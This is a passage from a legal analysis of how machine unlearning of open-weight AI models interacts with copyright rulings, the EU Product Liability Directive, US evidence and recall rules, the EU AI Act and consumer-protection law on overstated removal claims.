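Getty's appeal introduces another possible rule. As *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains, Getty argues that an infringing copy is any article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK. On that view, the file needn't contain a copy at all. The consequences for the novel would be roughly these:

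| | Munich: memorised text is a copy | High Court: the file must contain a copy | Getty on appeal: what matters is how the file was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past downloads of the original | The developer may owe damages | No claim over the file unless the publisher proves memorisation | Possibly a claim without that proof |
| Original still on the developer's page | The infringement continues | The same proof is necessary | The infringement may continue |
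| Unlearned version | Lawful if the novel is gone, doubtful if it is only hidden | Lawful if the novel is gone | Probably safe only after retraining without the novel |

The table covers only claims about the file and is partly inference, since neither court had to consider an unlearned checkpoint.

Unlearning doesn't cancel liability for past downloads. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) held Suno liable for damage going back to 1 July 2023 for four of the six works in the case, including damage from storing them as model parameters in Germany. A later, unlearned version could limit how long damages accumulate, but it wouldn't reduce what the developer already owed.

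Continued hosting is the easiest problem for the developer to fix. The Suno order forbids storing the songs in Germany as parameters of such a model or offering such a model there. Each breach can cost up to 250,000 euros. An open-weight developer under a similar order would have to stop offering the original in Germany. Companies that run the original on German servers could also face claims.

The developer's duty towards copies that other people have already downloaded is less clear. German copyright law lets a copyright owner demand that an infringer destroy the infringing copies it possesses and, where proportionate, recall infringing copies from distribution. The orders against Suno include neither requirement. One could argue that a developer should at least ask known mirrors to take the file down, but a court could hardly expect it to retrieve files from strangers.

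On the Munich view, the unlearned weights no longer contain a copy of the novel if it has been fully removed. If the update only suppresses the novel, the publisher can argue that it is still there and that people can perceive it with the right technical aid, such as a short round of further training. GEMA similarly argued that Suno's safeguards prevented recitation without addressing memorisation. The developer would reply that the Munich court relied on simple prompts, and that a model doesn't reproducibly contain a text that nobody can extract with simple prompts. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments.

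The Suno case also suggests how thoroughly a developer should test. GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and 124 times for another, then submitted the output that showed the infringement most clearly. GEMA said that its other prompts had produced infringing outputs too. If an unlearned model recited a passage only once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one recitation in 176 attempts would be

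1 − 0.99^176 ≈ 0.83.

So a developer who tries each prompt once or twice could miss something that a determined claimant would probably find.

Under the High Court's approach, a file can stop being an infringing copy. Smith cited an earlier ruling that a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it contained the copied work. By analogy, a checkpoint would stop being an infringing copy of the novel once it no longer contained the novel. Getty's argument would be much worse for approximate unlearning. Training the original model involved copying the novel, and the unlearned checkpoint is derived from that model, so even perfect erasure wouldn't change how the file was made, though retraining without the novel would.

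Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The firm suggests that providers may need to combine output filters, licences and retraining for future versions. An open-weight developer can't rely on the filters.

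The EU's Court of Justice may eventually clarify some of this. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its chatbot Gemini. The opinion concerns outputs, so it wouldn't by itself decide whether a downloadable model file is a copy.

In the United States, the main dispute has been whether training is fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in June 2025, the judge treated a model's ability to reproduce text from the books as evidence of possible harm to their market, without deciding whether the weights were copies. Meta had trained its models not to output certain text, and even with adversarial prompts the plaintiffs' expert could get no more than fifty words and punctuation marks from any of them. Cooper and colleagues likewise found little of Kadrey's own novel in Llama.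 A publisher would have better evidence if the model could reproduce its novel. Unlearning would help the developer defend the new version, but the publisher's expert could still download the original and test it.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Product liability covers physical injury and similar harm. Suppose a cleaning-advice app runs on the model and tells a user to remove a stain by mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner, and the user inhales chlorine gas.

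The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) lets people in this position claim compensation without proving fault. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover copyright infringement, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) also rule out claims for a privacy infringement alone. The person whose medical history leaked would have to show psychological injury or use data-protection law.

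The Directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 set that date, so older summaries give 9 December. Models released earlier generally stay under the previous law, from 1985, which doesn't mention software. If a developer applies unlearning to a 2025 model and publishes the result in 2027, the new version may therefore fall under clearer and stricter rules than the original.

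Software now counts as a product, whether people download it or use it online, and the recitals name AI systems among the examples. Information and "mere source code" don't count. Neither list mentions model weights. They seem closer to software, because they determine what the program does, but a developer could argue that they are only data until somebody builds a system around them, such as the finished cleaning app, which is clearly a product.

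Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a research model for anyone to use and modify would normally qualify. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid service has a weaker case, because supply in the course of business is commercial even when it is free. Some open-weight licences also restrict how people may use the model, while the recitals describe open-source licences as allowing anyone to run, change and redistribute the software. If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial app, a user injured by the app can claim from the app's maker but not from the model's developer.

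### Earlier defects and later updates

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7(3), a product isn't defective for the "sole reason" that somebody later supplies a better one, including an update. For the injury in 2027, the user therefore can't prove that the original was defective by pointing to the unlearned release alone. But the word "sole" allows other evidence. If the developer's own tests in 2026 had shown the model recommending toxic mixtures, the user could rely on those tests, and the later unlearning might make them more persuasive.

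If the user sues and shows a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which may include the tests, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

The developer would find it harder to escape liability for the 2028 injury from the original model. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but the dangerous advice was in the original from the start. The developer could instead try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. In countries that allow this defence, it may work for a surprising failure in 2027. The defence looks much weaker once the developer has found the problem and published a version without it, particularly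 if the developer still controls the product.

Under the Directive, control includes the ability to supply software updates. A developer of open weights can always publish another checkpoint, so a claimant could argue that the original remains within the developer's control for years. The developer would answer that it can't install anything on other people's machines. The recitals give this answer some support, because a manufacturer isn't liable if the owner fails to install a security update it supplied. They also state that the Directive creates no obligation to provide updates, but that statement concerns products that become unsafe because an update is missing, and it doesn't clearly excuse a defect that was there from the beginning.

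It also matters who failed to switch to the unlearned model. If the injured person ran the old model at home and carelessly ignored the developer's warning, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. If the app's maker ignored it, any liability the developer has to the user stays the same. The user could then claim the full amount from either company, and the two would divide the cost under national law. Somebody who merges the checkpoints to restore the removed chemistry knowledge and offers the result commercially may become liable as its manufacturer if the change counts as substantial.

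Finally, the unlearned version may itself cause an injury. Suppose the developer removed so much chemistry knowledge that the model can no longer warn users against mixing bleach with acid, and the app tells a user that the mixture is safe. The developer can't avoid liability by arguing that the update introduced the defect, because the developer supplied the update. Safety testing should therefore include questions where the removed knowledge would have protected the user.

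The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. For an ordinary injury caused by the original model released in January 2027, a user would have to start a case by January 2037, though copies of the file may well last longer.

### American rules on repairs, warnings and recalls

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and it isn't settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed. A free file of weights is less like an ordinary product than that app.

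Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, an injured person can't prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by showing that measures taken later would have made the injury less likely. The rule is meant to let companies fix problems without creating evidence against themselves. A court may still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

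In a suit over the 2027 injury, the rule bars using the January 2028 release to prove a defect. But if the developer tells the jury that nobody could have removed the dangerous chemistry without ruining the model, the user's lawyer can ask to present the unlearned checkpoint in reply. The developer can avoid this by not disputing feasibility.

Rule 407 doesn't apply to the June 2028 injury from the original model, because the developer had already released the unlearned version by then. The committee that revised the rule in 1997 said that it doesn't cover measures taken before the injury. The injured person can try to use the unlearned release to show that the developer knew about the danger and had a remedy, although the judge may exclude the evidence if it would be unfairly prejudicial. The developer can use the same release to show that it acted responsibly. If the unlearned version injures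 somebody and the developer then publishes a third checkpoint, Rule 407 applies to the third checkpoint just as it applied to the second after the 2027 injury.

State courts have their own versions of this rule. In 1974, California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* that the state's version doesn't apply to strict product liability. In a strict liability suit there, a plaintiff could use the unlearned release as evidence against the developer, even over the 2027 injury.

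Many states also require some sellers to warn customers about dangers that they discover after a sale, though the details vary and some states reject a general duty. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that doesn't bind courts by itself, asks whether a reasonable seller would have given a warning. It considers:

- whether the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk
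- whether it can identify people who are probably unaware of that risk
- whether a warning could reach them and they could act on it
- whether the risk justifies the effort

For open weights, these factors support much the same steps as the GDPR's duty to inform others. The developer would publish a notice and contact the main hosts and repackagers, but not every anonymous downloader. An unlearned version makes the warning more useful because people can switch to it. If courts treat the model as a product, a developer that discovers a serious physical danger and says nothing would be taking a considerable risk.

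The Restatement's duty to recall is narrower. A seller must recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation requires it, but a seller that chooses to recall one must do so with reasonable care. A developer that announces a "recall" of its old weights could therefore take on a duty it didn't have before. If it only means to remove the file from its page and recommend the new one, it should say so.

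### Recall under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of such a model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, but it doesn't appear to have announced a recall of an open-weight model.

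The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not separately for models. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop it from being made available on the market. Recalling one means trying to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the same meanings apply to models, a developer can easily withdraw a model from its own page but has no obvious way to recall copies that other people have downloaded.

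Both definitions refer to measures that aim at a result. On a sensible reading, the developer would therefore have to withdraw the original and notify the holders it can reach, roughly as data-protection law requires, but wouldn't be liable for each copy that survives. This is an interpretation, and the Commission could demand more in a serious case.

The power in Article 93 applies to providers. A hosting site or a hobbyist who mirrors the weights usually isn't a provider, so the Commission would have to rely on other laws or voluntary cooperation to reach them. National authorities can separately order the correction, withdrawal or recall of AI systems that present a risk. That power could cover the cleaning app even if its maker had no part in training the model.

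An unlearned version could avert a withdrawal or recall. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider and, for a model with systemic risk, can make the provider's offer to reduce that risk binding. For a model that is already public, an offer to unlearn would be inadequate if it covered only the next release. The Commission should also ask what the provider will do about the original weights.

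Recall does little about existing copies, so most of the useful work has to be done before release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models accordingly encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release. But following the code doesn't settle copyright claims. Suno argued that complying with the AI Act was enough, and Simmons & Simmons report that the Munich court firmly rejected this argument.

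### Evidence of care and exaggerated claims

Unlearning is better evidence that a developer took care than that it was at fault earlier. In a negligence case, the developer can use it to show that it looked for problems and dealt with one at its own expense. If it published the unlearned version, withdrew the original and warned the companies it could reach, it has a good defense against a claim about a copy of the original that somebody kept. But if it left both files on its page, the unlearned version mainly shows that it knew about the danger and had a safer file to offer. Care matters less under the EU Directive, where liability doesn't depend on fault.

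If the release of the unlearned model is treated as an admission that removal was feasible, it is weak evidence about the period before the release and much stronger evidence about the period after. An approximate method that works in January 2028 may not have been usable in January 2027, but the developer would find it difficult to claim in June 2028 that a cleaner version was impossible.

The developer also takes a legal risk if it exaggerates what unlearning has achieved. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading commercial practices. In 2021, the FTC settled a case against the photo app company Everalbum, which it accused of keeping the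 photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. The case concerned stored data rather than failed unlearning, but a false promise that someone's data has been removed from a model is similar.

A developer's statement that "we have removed the novel from our models" is false if it still offers the original model. The statement may also be false of the new version, because many approximate unlearning methods hide text without erasing it. A developer that knows about this research but has never tested whether further training brings the text back would struggle to show that it had adequate evidence for the claim. It would be safer to say that it had changed this version to recite less of the novel, and to describe the tests.

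Exaggerated claims can also affect product liability. Under the EU Directive, how much safety people may expect from a product depends partly on how it is presented. If the developer advertises that its model "can no longer give dangerous chemical advice", the cleaning app's maker may drop a filter it would otherwise have kept. The advertisement also gives the injured user a better argument that the product was defective. A disclaimer in the licence can't remove the developer's liability to that user.

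Even an honest test cannot establish that the model never recites the novel. If 1,000 independent prompts produce no recitation, the true rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At a million such prompts a day, that would be up to 3,000 recitations. The developer can defend only the narrower claim that the model did not recite the novel in 1,000 attempts.
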